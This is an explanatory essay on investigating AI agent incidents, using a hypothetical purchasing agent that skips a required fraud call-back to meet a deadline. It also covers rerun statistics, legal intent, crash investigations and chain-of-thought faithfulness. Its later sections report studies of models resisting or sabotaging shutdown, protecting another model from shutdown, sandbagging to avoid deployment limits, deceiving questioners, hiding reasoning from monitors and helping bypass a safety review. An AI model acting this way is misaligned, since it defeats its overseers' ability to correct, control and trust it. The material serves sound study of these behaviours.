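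An updated model or a corrected supplier file can also change the result. Rerunning the agent many times can't average out those changes, since every rerun would use the same updated model or corrected file.

### Checking which model wrote the text

An investigator can test whether a particular model wrote a transcript by giving a trusted copy of the model the recorded input and response, then reading off the probability it assigns to each token in the response. The copy doesn't have to reproduce the response word for word. Small rounding differences barely affect the probabilities, and one unlikely word doesn't change the text tested after it, because the test always follows the recorded response.

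Suppose, using invented figures, that the recorded tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.60 under the model the company names and 0.57 under another candidate. Over 300 tokens, the text is then (0.60 ÷ 0.57)³⁰⁰, or about five million, times more probable under the named model. A passage that an engineer typed in afterwards might also look unusually improbable, though models sometimes choose improbable words.

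The test needs the complete input and the model's original text, so a summary of the chain of thought would not be enough. It can compare only the candidates the investigator thinks to try. Two versions of the same model may assign nearly equal probabilities to the text, and a short response would then not be enough to tell them apart.

### Keeping the old model

Both re-execution and the probability test require the model's weights, and a provider may stop offering the model before a lawsuit ends. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. It promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model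 to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. They are valuable to investigators because nobody can restore weights after the last copy is gone. But the commitment doesn't include continued access to the models. Anthropic was still exploring whether to keep some retired models available when it made the promise, and has since kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying Claude subscribers and, on request, through its API. For any other retired model, a court might have to order Anthropic to run it, and Anthropic could be a party to the case.

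"Significant internal use" is also open to interpretation. An experimental version that ran for one night in a laboratory's own tests might not qualify, even if it caused a breach. A laboratory that discovers a breach should save the exact version involved, even if it never plans to release that version.

*On model weight preservation* imagines a model with dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, which its developer has to shut down in an emergency. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. This is a reasonable objection to keeping everything, but deleting the weights would rule out reruns when investigators most needed them. Investigators would have only playback, so the developer should at least preserve every transcript before deleting the model.

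Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts. An interview can't replace the weights, because the interviewer would not have known to ask about this supplier's invoice. Companies that use open-weight models are in a better position because they can store a copy of the weights and the software that ran them.

### What repeated reruns support

An agent may act differently each time it runs, so one rerun provides little evidence. Hagar designed the research tool TRACE to repeat every test and treat each run as one sample from a range of possible behaviour, in order to estimate how often the agent does something under stated conditions.

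Suppose the manufacturer reruns the purchasing agent 100 times and it asks for a call every time. The agent may still skip the check occasionally. If it does so at a rate of p, the chance of 100 clean reruns is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. At that rate, a company that handles 400 changed bank accounts a year could still have about 12 skipped checks. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 clean reruns to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

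Reruns that don't repeat the failure cast little doubt on the original transcript. Investigators are looking at the original run because it went wrong, perhaps after thousands that went well. If the agent skips a check once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing a skip in 100 reruns is less than 10 per cent.

A counterfactual rerun compares how often an agent does something with and without a particular input. In another version of the case, the email contains the sentence "The call-back for this account is already complete." The agent skips the check in 30 of 50 reruns with the sentence (60 per cent) and in 4 of 50 without it (8 per cent), a difference of 52 percentage points. The samples are small, so the 95 per cent range for the true difference is wide, from about 34 to 65 points, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. The sentence clearly makes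 the agent more likely to skip the check under these conditions.

That doesn't prove that the sentence caused the original payment. The agent skipped the check in four reruns without the sentence, so about four of the 30 skips with it would probably have happened anyway. If the sentence never makes the agent more careful, it caused about 26 of the 30, or 87 per cent. It therefore probably caused the agent to skip the check in the original run, but the agent might have done so anyway. This might persuade a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would want stronger evidence.

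Deleting a sentence from the email also shortens it, so a better control is to replace the sentence with a harmless one of similar length. TRACE can give the agent fixed search results while the researcher changes one other part of its setup. It also runs the conditions in random order, so that if a provider updates its model halfway through, the update doesn't affect only one condition. Investigators should decide in advance which inputs to change, because someone who tries 20 changes has a good chance of finding one that seems to matter through luck alone.

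They also need to use the original model. In Hagar's election study, a stored note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources presenting misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points overall, but the effect varied substantially between models. Testing the purchasing agent's successor could therefore lead them to the wrong conclusion about the agent that made the payment.

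The settings have to match too. At temperature zero with Thinking Machines' corrected calculations, 100 reruns would produce the same answer 100 times and count as a single observation. This helps an investigator test whether a model could have produced a particular text. To estimate how often the purchasing agent skips the check, the investigator needs random sampling at the original temperature of 0.7.

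### What if the agent takes the rerun for a test?

A model might follow the call-back rule because it suspects that someone is watching. Reruns would then make the model look more careful than it is in ordinary work. The opposite error is also possible if a model takes more risks because it thinks the money isn't real.

A model can respond only to its input, so if investigators give the same model exactly the text it received before the original payment, it cannot tell the rerun from the real event. It may still suspect a test, but it was just as likely to suspect one the first time. Rerunning the single decision is therefore much more reliable than rerunning the whole task.

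The reply stops working once the rerun departs from the record. A simulated clerk who answers instantly, a payment service that returns "test successful", or the labels in a redacted transcript could reveal to the agent that the run isn't live. Closed models are also harder to replay because the provider may insert instructions that the operator never sees, and may have changed them since the original run.

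Investigators can measure how much an agent's behavior depends on whether it treats the exercise as a test. They could add a line saying that the exercise is a test, run the agent 50 times with that line and 50 times without it, and compare how often the agent asks for a call. If the rates are similar, test awareness is less likely to explain the results, although the line might also have little effect if the agent was already treating the exercise as a test. Investigators can also search the chain of thought for remarks about tests, but test awareness may not appear there.

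The investigator can also compare the reruns with the agent's ordinary runs. If the agent skipped the call for 6 of the last 40 changed accounts in the manufacturer's archive, but skips none in 100 reruns of similar invoices, the reruns are probably not reproducing its normal behaviour. The investigator should then look for differences between the two, starting with the simulated tools and any redacted text.

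## What is intent, and what have recordings shown of it in people?

Counterfactual reruns can show which inputs change what an agent does. A prosecutor would also ask whether anyone meant to cause the harm. Investigators have asked this about people for much longer than about agents, and they have sometimes failed to answer it even with good recordings.

### What the law means by intent

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template from the American Law Institute that many US states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind. The table applies them to a human clerk who pays the 48,000 euros.

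| State of mind | Meaning | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to bring about the result | Works with the fraudster and wants him to have the money |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that the result will follow | Has found out that the account is a fraudster's, but pays to clear his desk |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that a changed account may mean fraud, and pays without the call |
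| Negligence | Fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Doesn't notice that the account has changed |

"Intent" sometimes means only wanting a result (the first row) and sometimes also includes foreseeing it as practically certain (the second row). Lawyers call the first direct intent and the second indirect or oblique intent. In English murder cases since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find intent if the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain.

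Motive is the reason behind a purpose. The clerk might want the money for gambling debts or a sick child. Prosecutors usually don't have to prove a motive, although juries find purpose easier to believe when they hear one. A plan is a decision made before the act about how to carry it out. In many US states, premeditation separates first-degree murder from lesser kinds. Plans also help investigators because people often leave traces of them before the act.

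### Anscombe's question and Bratman's plans

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. His one act is then intentional as sawing a plank but not as sawing Smith's plank.

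The purchasing agent's payment can also be described in several ways: paying an invoice, paying without the required call, and paying a fraudster. If the agent misread the policy, it did only the first intentionally. If it knowingly skipped the call, it did the second intentionally too. Nothing in the sample record suggests that it intended to pay a fraudster. An investigator who reports that the agent "acted intentionally" should therefore specify what it did intentionally.

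Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as a commitment, not just a wish. Someone who has settled on a goal works out the means, rules out options that conflict with it, and adjusts when an obstacle comes up. Records can capture some of this. If the payment tool had blocked the first attempt and the agent had split the invoice into two smaller payments, that would be much better evidence of a settled aim than a single skipped call.

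### A definition that investigators can test on a machine

Anscombe's question is hard to put to software. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simpler idea: someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a test that compares the action taken with an alternative. If *a* is the action, *a′* the alternative, *O* the outcome and *U* the value the agent expects, the agent intended *O* when

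U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O guaranteed to turn out as it would have under a)

In words, if the agent were sure of getting the outcome anyway, the alternative would be at least as good as the action it chose. Because an agent may act for several reasons at once, the full definition allows a set of outcomes in place of *O*, as long as no smaller set would pass the test.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Under their definition, Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition therefore covers only direct intent, and a court could still find that Bob destroyed the car knowingly.

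Suppose the purchasing agent values a payment by noon at 10 and a payment in the afternoon at 6, and gives no weight to who receives the money. Asking for a call delays the payment until the afternoon.

| What is guaranteed | Pay at once | Ask for a call | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | |
| The payment goes through by noon | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The fraudster gets the money | 10 | 6 | No |

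Based on these figures, the agent intended to finish by noon. Under the definition, it also intended to skip the call, because skipping it was a necessary means of finishing on time. It did not intend to pay a fraudster. A person who did the same, knowing why the rule existed, would look reckless about the loss.

Nobody can read such values directly from a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They describe a game-playing program trained in levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When researchers placed the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it had not been playing to get the coin. In the purchasing case, an investigator could rerun the task with the call-back tool promising an answer within a minute. If the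 agent then asked for the call, that would be evidence that it had originally skipped the call to save time.

The test can mislead when the change alters more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the added sentence mentioned it. A promise of quick calls might similarly draw the purchasing agent's attention to a rule it had overlooked. The behavioural version also assumes that the agent adapts well to any change in its circumstances, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models do this.

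The answer can also depend on how the investigator describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts towards one man, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The person who diverted the trolley intended only to hit the man if the investigator treats the hit and the death as separate events, but intended the death if the investigator treats them as one. Opposing lawyers could each choose the description that helped their case.

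### Germanwings 9525: a deliberate act

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf descended into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report a year later.

The flight data showed that someone changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within a minute of the captain leaving the cockpit, and adjusted the target speed several times during the descent. The voice recorder picked up the door buzzer, calls over the interphone, the captain's shouts, blows on the door, and steady breathing inside the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, was alone there and did not answer anyone.

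Two days after the crash, a French prosecutor announced that Lubitz appeared to have acted deliberately. Investigators had the voice recording by then but had not found the flight data recorder. The breathing and silence on the recording could also have come from a pilot who had collapsed. The flight data later made that explanation very hard to maintain, because it showed that the speed was adjusted repeatedly, which an unconscious pilot could not have done.

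On the earlier flight to Barcelona that morning, the target altitude was also set to 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody noticed because the aircraft was already descending under air traffic control's instructions. This looked like a rehearsal, which data from the later flight alone could not have shown.

The recordings showed that Lubitz acted deliberately, but not why. To establish his motive, the BEA relied on medical records of his depression and of a doctor's recommendation, two weeks before the crash, that he enter a psychiatric hospital. German prosecutors also found searches about suicide methods and cockpit doors on his tablet. The BEA concluded that he had planned the crash to kill himself. The finding is strong because evidence from before the flight and outside the aircraft was consistent with the data from both recorders.

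### EgyptAir 990: one set of recordings, two readings

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing 217 people. The relief first officer, Gameel Al-Batouti, was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle and the nose dropped. He repeated an Arabic phrase meaning "I rely on God". The captain returned and asked what was happening. The engines' fuel switches then moved to cutoff. The captain asked whether Al-Batouti had shut down the engines and told Al-Batouti to pull with him.

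The NTSB and the Egyptian authorities agreed on most of what the recorders had captured but disagreed about what it meant. Near the end, the left and right elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, moved in opposite directions. The NTSB thought this fitted one pilot pulling on the controls while the other pushed. The Egyptian investigators argued that Al-Batouti had not caused the dive on purpose and that a mechanical fault in the elevator system could explain it.

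The NTSB relied mainly on engineering evidence. Its investigators simulated elevator failures and found none that matched the flight data. They also judged that a crew could have recovered from the failures they tested. In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to Al-Batouti's control inputs but added that the "reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined."

The evidence probably went no further than that. The prayer was weak evidence of his intentions, because many Egyptians use the phrase when they begin an ordinary task. Early news reports also quoted him as saying that he had made his decision, but officials later said those words were not on the tape. A reader of an agent's transcript could make a similar mistake by giving one striking sentence more weight than the record of what the agent did.

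### Air India 171: no finding yet

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing* quotes the preliminary report from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, which found that the two fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. According to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the pilots moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover.

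The preliminary report paraphrased the exchange, did not identify the speakers, and did not establish why the switches had moved. Hindustan Times reads too much into the denial in suggesting that it points towards an unintentional cutoff. The pilot who denied moving the switches may have been telling the truth, lying, or unaware of what his hand had done. The one who asked could have moved them himself. It is also possible that neither pilot touched them.

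In July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, which is meant to prevent accidental movement, according to *Air India Crash* (2026). The manufacturer's facility in Seattle was still examining the complete thrust control module. The locking result makes an accidental knock less likely, but it doesn't rule out every technical fault or show who moved the switches.

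The AAIB has also prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from sources such as records and interviews. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the bureau cited an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the recording to any outside committee or the public. The prohibition protects the crew's privacy, but it makes the families rely on the bureau's interpretation of an ambiguous exchange.

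As of early December 2026, there is no official finding that either pilot of the crashed Air India jet acted deliberately. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that on 18 November, at a hearing on a petition from the captain's father for an independent inquiry, the government's lawyer described the investigation as almost finished. On 30 November, a pilots' federation asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. The federation did not claim that the earlier failure had caused the crash. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) noted that the final report still had no publication date.

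### Coscia: intent behind a trading program

*United States v. Coscia* is closer to the purchasing case, because software carried out the acts. In 2011, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small one. Once the small order was filled, the programs cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in reverse. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. To convict him of spoofing, prosecutors had to prove that he already meant to cancel the large orders when his programs placed them.

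Michael Coscia was convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. Honest traders often cancel orders too, and the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2017 relied partly on the pattern of his orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

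The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy" and be used to "pump" the market. The programs were built to cancel those orders if they were at risk of being filled. Coscia argued that he had been willing to trade on every order, but the design made that hard to believe.

The intent was Coscia's, and the evidence for it was in his instructions and the resulting design, so the court did not need to decide whether the programs intended anything. If a manager had told a developer to make the purchasing agent ignore call-backs near a deadline, the developer's testimony and the system prompt's change history might establish the manager's intent better than any transcript of the payment.

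Statistics can also help when there is no such witness. Suppose the agent had skipped the call for 6 of the last 40 changed accounts, and all six were among the 15 whose invoices had a same-day deadline. If skips were unrelated to deadlines, this overlap would occur by chance about once in 770 times. The pattern would suggest that deadlines affected the agent's choices, but not that anyone had designed it to behave that way.

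### Slow motion and apparent intent

The way a recording is played may also lead viewers to see more intent in it. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments in which 1,610 people watched either surveillance footage of a real murder or a replay of a violent tackle in American football. Some saw the clip at normal speed and others in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to judge the act intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to think.

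In the murder experiment, participants imagined that they were jurors. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports the best-known result, that slow motion made a unanimous vote for first-degree murder nearly four times as likely. That figure is for simulated juries assembled from individual answers, and it exaggerates the change in any one juror. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 75 per cent chance of voting for murder, all 12 do so about 3 per cent of the time. Raising each juror's chance by nine percentage points, to 84 per cent, would roughly quadruple the share of unanimous juries, to about 12 per cent.

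Even when told how much time had really passed, slow-motion viewers still felt that the person had had longer to act, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. John Lewis, who was convicted of murdering a Philadelphia police officer, appealed over the slow-motion video shown to his jury. The prosecution answered that the jurors had seen the video at both speeds, according to WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*.

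Later work with sports officials is less consistent. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion made football referees more likely to choose a heavier punishment, but it did not measure perceived intent directly. Mather and Breivik (2020) did so in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showing 80 elite English officials 60 incidents at normal or quarter speed. The officials called 53.8 per cent of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion did make red-card offences look worse and yellow-card offences look milder.

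Mather and Breivik object that the original football experiment used only one tackle and non-expert viewers. But in their own comparison every clip lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed versions showed four times as much of the play, and the extra context could have affected the officials' judgements. Together, the studies show that slow motion can bias ordinary viewers of some clips, but not that it always does or that trained reviewers share the bias.

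Replaying an agent's run is somewhat like watching a video in slow motion. In the sample record, the purchasing agent pays one second after writing its reasoning, but an investigator might study those two lines for an hour. Studying them for that long can make it seem as if the agent had many chances to reconsider. Clock time is a poor measure of how much a model deliberates, since it can write several sentences in a second. The amount it wrote about the check before paying, three sentences in this case, might be a better measure. None of these experiments used agent transcripts, so the size of any similar bias is unknown.

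### Reading a record when the ending is known

An investigator almost always knows how the run ended, and so may be subject to hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them who had won. Those people rated that result as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

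Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of fault. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those told only what the city knew beforehand, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57 per cent thought the city negligent for not taking it.

Harm can also change judgements of intent. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe used two versions of a story in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82 per cent of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. Someone who knows that 48,000 euros went to a fraudster may therefore be too ready to conclude that the agent skipped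 the call on purpose.

Investigators can reduce these effects by hiding the outcome from reviewers. In the example above, the manufacturer's archive contains six earlier runs in which the agent skipped the call and the invoice was genuine. Someone outside the inquiry could mix the fraudulent run with those six, remove everything after the payment, and ask reviewers to judge what the agent had recognised about the rule and the risk in each run. If they rated all seven alike, the loss of the money would be no evidence of the agent's intent that morning.

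Reviewers should write down their judgements before they learn which run caused the loss, and see each run at its original pace before they study it line by line. Football's rule-makers similarly recommend that video referees generally use slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of a foul or whether a handball was an offence.

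## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Andreas Lubitz said nothing in the cockpit to explain what he was doing. The purchasing agent did write an explanation just before it paid: "The account has changed, so the policy requires a call. That could take until this afternoon. The invoice looks normal, so I will pay now." An investigator will want to conclude that the agent knew the rule and skipped the call to save time. That conclusion needs four premises:

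1. The record contains all of the agent's reasoning.
2. The reasoning influenced the payment.
3. It gives the real ground for the payment and leaves out nothing that mattered more.
4. Acting on that ground amounts to intent.

Most of the research concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reports what in fact led to the action.

### Does the record contain all the reasoning?

A provider may supply only a summary of the reasoning. Even the raw text can be incomplete, because a model does a lot of computation before it writes each word. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a case in which a model ignored a calculator's wrong output and gave the right answer. The problem was simple enough that the model had apparently solved it while reading it, and its text did not mention that the calculator's answer was different.

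Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same parts of a model several times before the next word appears. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, even if Astra's own was no harder to follow.

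Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the overview, Astra had more control over its chain of thought and included less incriminating information in it.

### What models leave out

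To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions with a built-in bias. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)", and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

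In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, compared answers with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

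How often a model acknowledges an influence depends heavily on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Therefore, nobody can apply a percentage from one of these studies to the purchasing agent.

The studies do establish that when an agent's written reasoning omits a factor, the omission is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. In the version of the case where the email says the call-back is already complete, that claim could have led to the payment even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it.

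Planted hints are also artificial. Karvonen and colleagues instead collected odd behaviour from real and simulated conversations, then had an AI investigator edit each prompt to find what caused the behaviour. In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. In another case, a model helped an employee get round a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a system prompt instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

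A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars. On reasoning models, the method found many causes that a reader could not easily predict from the visible reasoning, and some of that reasoning did not accurately reflect why the model acted. But most of the experiments ran with written reasoning switched off, so they don't measure how often such reasoning misleads.

### Where written reasoning is more reliable

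A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and their reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint. This is encouraging for investigations of agents that plan a break-in over many steps. The finding helps less in the purchasing case, because an agent can pay an invoice without working anything out.

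Written reasoning is also useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson gave the open model Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing task with unreliable clues. The model could cheat by reading the file that contained the answer. Whether its reasoning considered cheating was a very good predictor of whether it went on to cheat, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

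A company can accept a monitor that reads thousands of runs and misses some, but an investigator has to explain a single run, which may be one the monitor missed.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the monitoring of AI reasoning valuable but "fragile". One cause, according to Ezell and colleagues, is that a model can learn to hide cheating instead of stopping it if developers penalise it for reasoning about cheating. Investigators should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

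On this evidence, a chain of thought shows what an agent had taken in better than it shows why the agent acted. The purchasing agent wrote that the account had changed and that the policy required a call. Both statements are correct and specific to this invoice, and the agent could hardly have written them without processing the rule and the supplier's file. The remark about the delay is weaker evidence, since the agent could have written it to justify a payment it was going to make anyway.

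### Did the reasoning influence the payment?

Resampling means letting a model continue again from a chosen point in its own text. Aditya and Gerson used it to study a lie told by the model R1. In their scenario, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted that it had made a test too easy because it objected to the results being used for autonomous weapons. When later asked whether anything about the test had been suspicious, R1 deceived the questioner in 46.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.4 per cent when the note instead described tampering by an employee.

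R1's reasoning often referred to the earlier copy. To test whether those sentences mattered, the researchers went back to the first one, had R1 continue from that point, and rejected every new sentence about the copy. The deception rate fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent, so the sentences had some influence, but R1 often deceived without them.

An investigator could resample the purchasing run in the same way. The figures here are invented:

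| Where the model starts again | Pays without a call, out of 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 40 |
| After "… so the policy requires a call." | 30 |
| After "That could take until this afternoon." | 75 |
| After "… so I will pay now." | 99 |

The jump from 30 to 75 would show that the sentence about the delay made payment more likely. The last row shows only that the agent followed its own plan.

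To test whether the deadline mattered, the investigator should delete "by noon" from the user's request and rerun the model from the point before its reasoning began. If the model skipped the call in only 2 of 100 reruns, the deadline was probably a cause. If it still skipped the call in 40 and gave other reasons, the remark about the afternoon would look like a rationalisation.

### When a clearer instruction removes the behaviour

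Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reran a version of the experiment later that year to find the cause.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to fetch each problem. With the third problem came a message that running the command again would shut down its machine. DeepMind counted only an immediate use of the command as compliance, so a model that looked around first counted as resisting. It ran 1,000 episodes for each version:

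| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

When Gemini resisted despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the clearest instructions. DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

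*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance without ending it. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and found that they worked less well than its own.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later study of more than 100,000 trials, found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The purchasing agent's call-back rule was in its system prompt, while the noon deadline came from the user.

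A commenter on DeepMind's study objected that a model might reason that staying on helps it finish its task, yet still obey an explicit order because it treats the order as more important. Obeying would not show that the reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and protecting the current task were enough to explain the results, so the experiment was not evidence of a general drive to survive. The reply is persuasive about survival drives, but the objection still matters for incident investigations. If a clearer instruction stops an agent from skipping calls, investigators learn how to prevent the next skip, but not why the agent skipped the first one.

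The clarification also has to work as intended. Aditya and Gerson tested models that deliberately did badly in maths after reading that a high score would stop their deployment. Two thorough rewrites of the instructions, used together, cut this behaviour from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent of R1's runs. Adding one sentence about wanting an accurate picture of R1's abilities cut it only to 34.9 per cent, because R1 often noted the sentence in its reasoning and then argued its way round it. An investigator who tried only that sentence might have wrongly ruled out confusion as the main cause.

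Ambiguity doesn't explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that another DeepMind team found almost no scheming once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said they had used no such language, and in their tests Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. The two models had a history of friendly interaction.

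*How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns researchers that conflicting directives can produce behaviour that looks like a motive but is an artefact of the set-up. In an incident investigation, such a conflict may be the cause the investigator is looking for.

### Several motives at once

A chain of thought can include the real reason for an action among several others, with little indication of which mattered most. Aditya and Gerson asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose technology helped to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to investors. Removing the ethical content from the company's documents cut this to 35 per cent, a much larger effect than any other single change had. Yet when the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in 97 per cent of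 cases, legal compliance in 96 per cent and ethical concerns in only 84 per cent.

One cause can also hide the effect of another. At first, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden cut warnings only from 65 to 59 per cent. After the researchers removed several stronger influences, the same move cut warnings from 19 to 3 per cent. Similarly, deleting the noon deadline might change little if the invoice's ordinary appearance was enough to make the purchasing agent pay. Investigators should therefore test likely causes in combination as well as one at a time.

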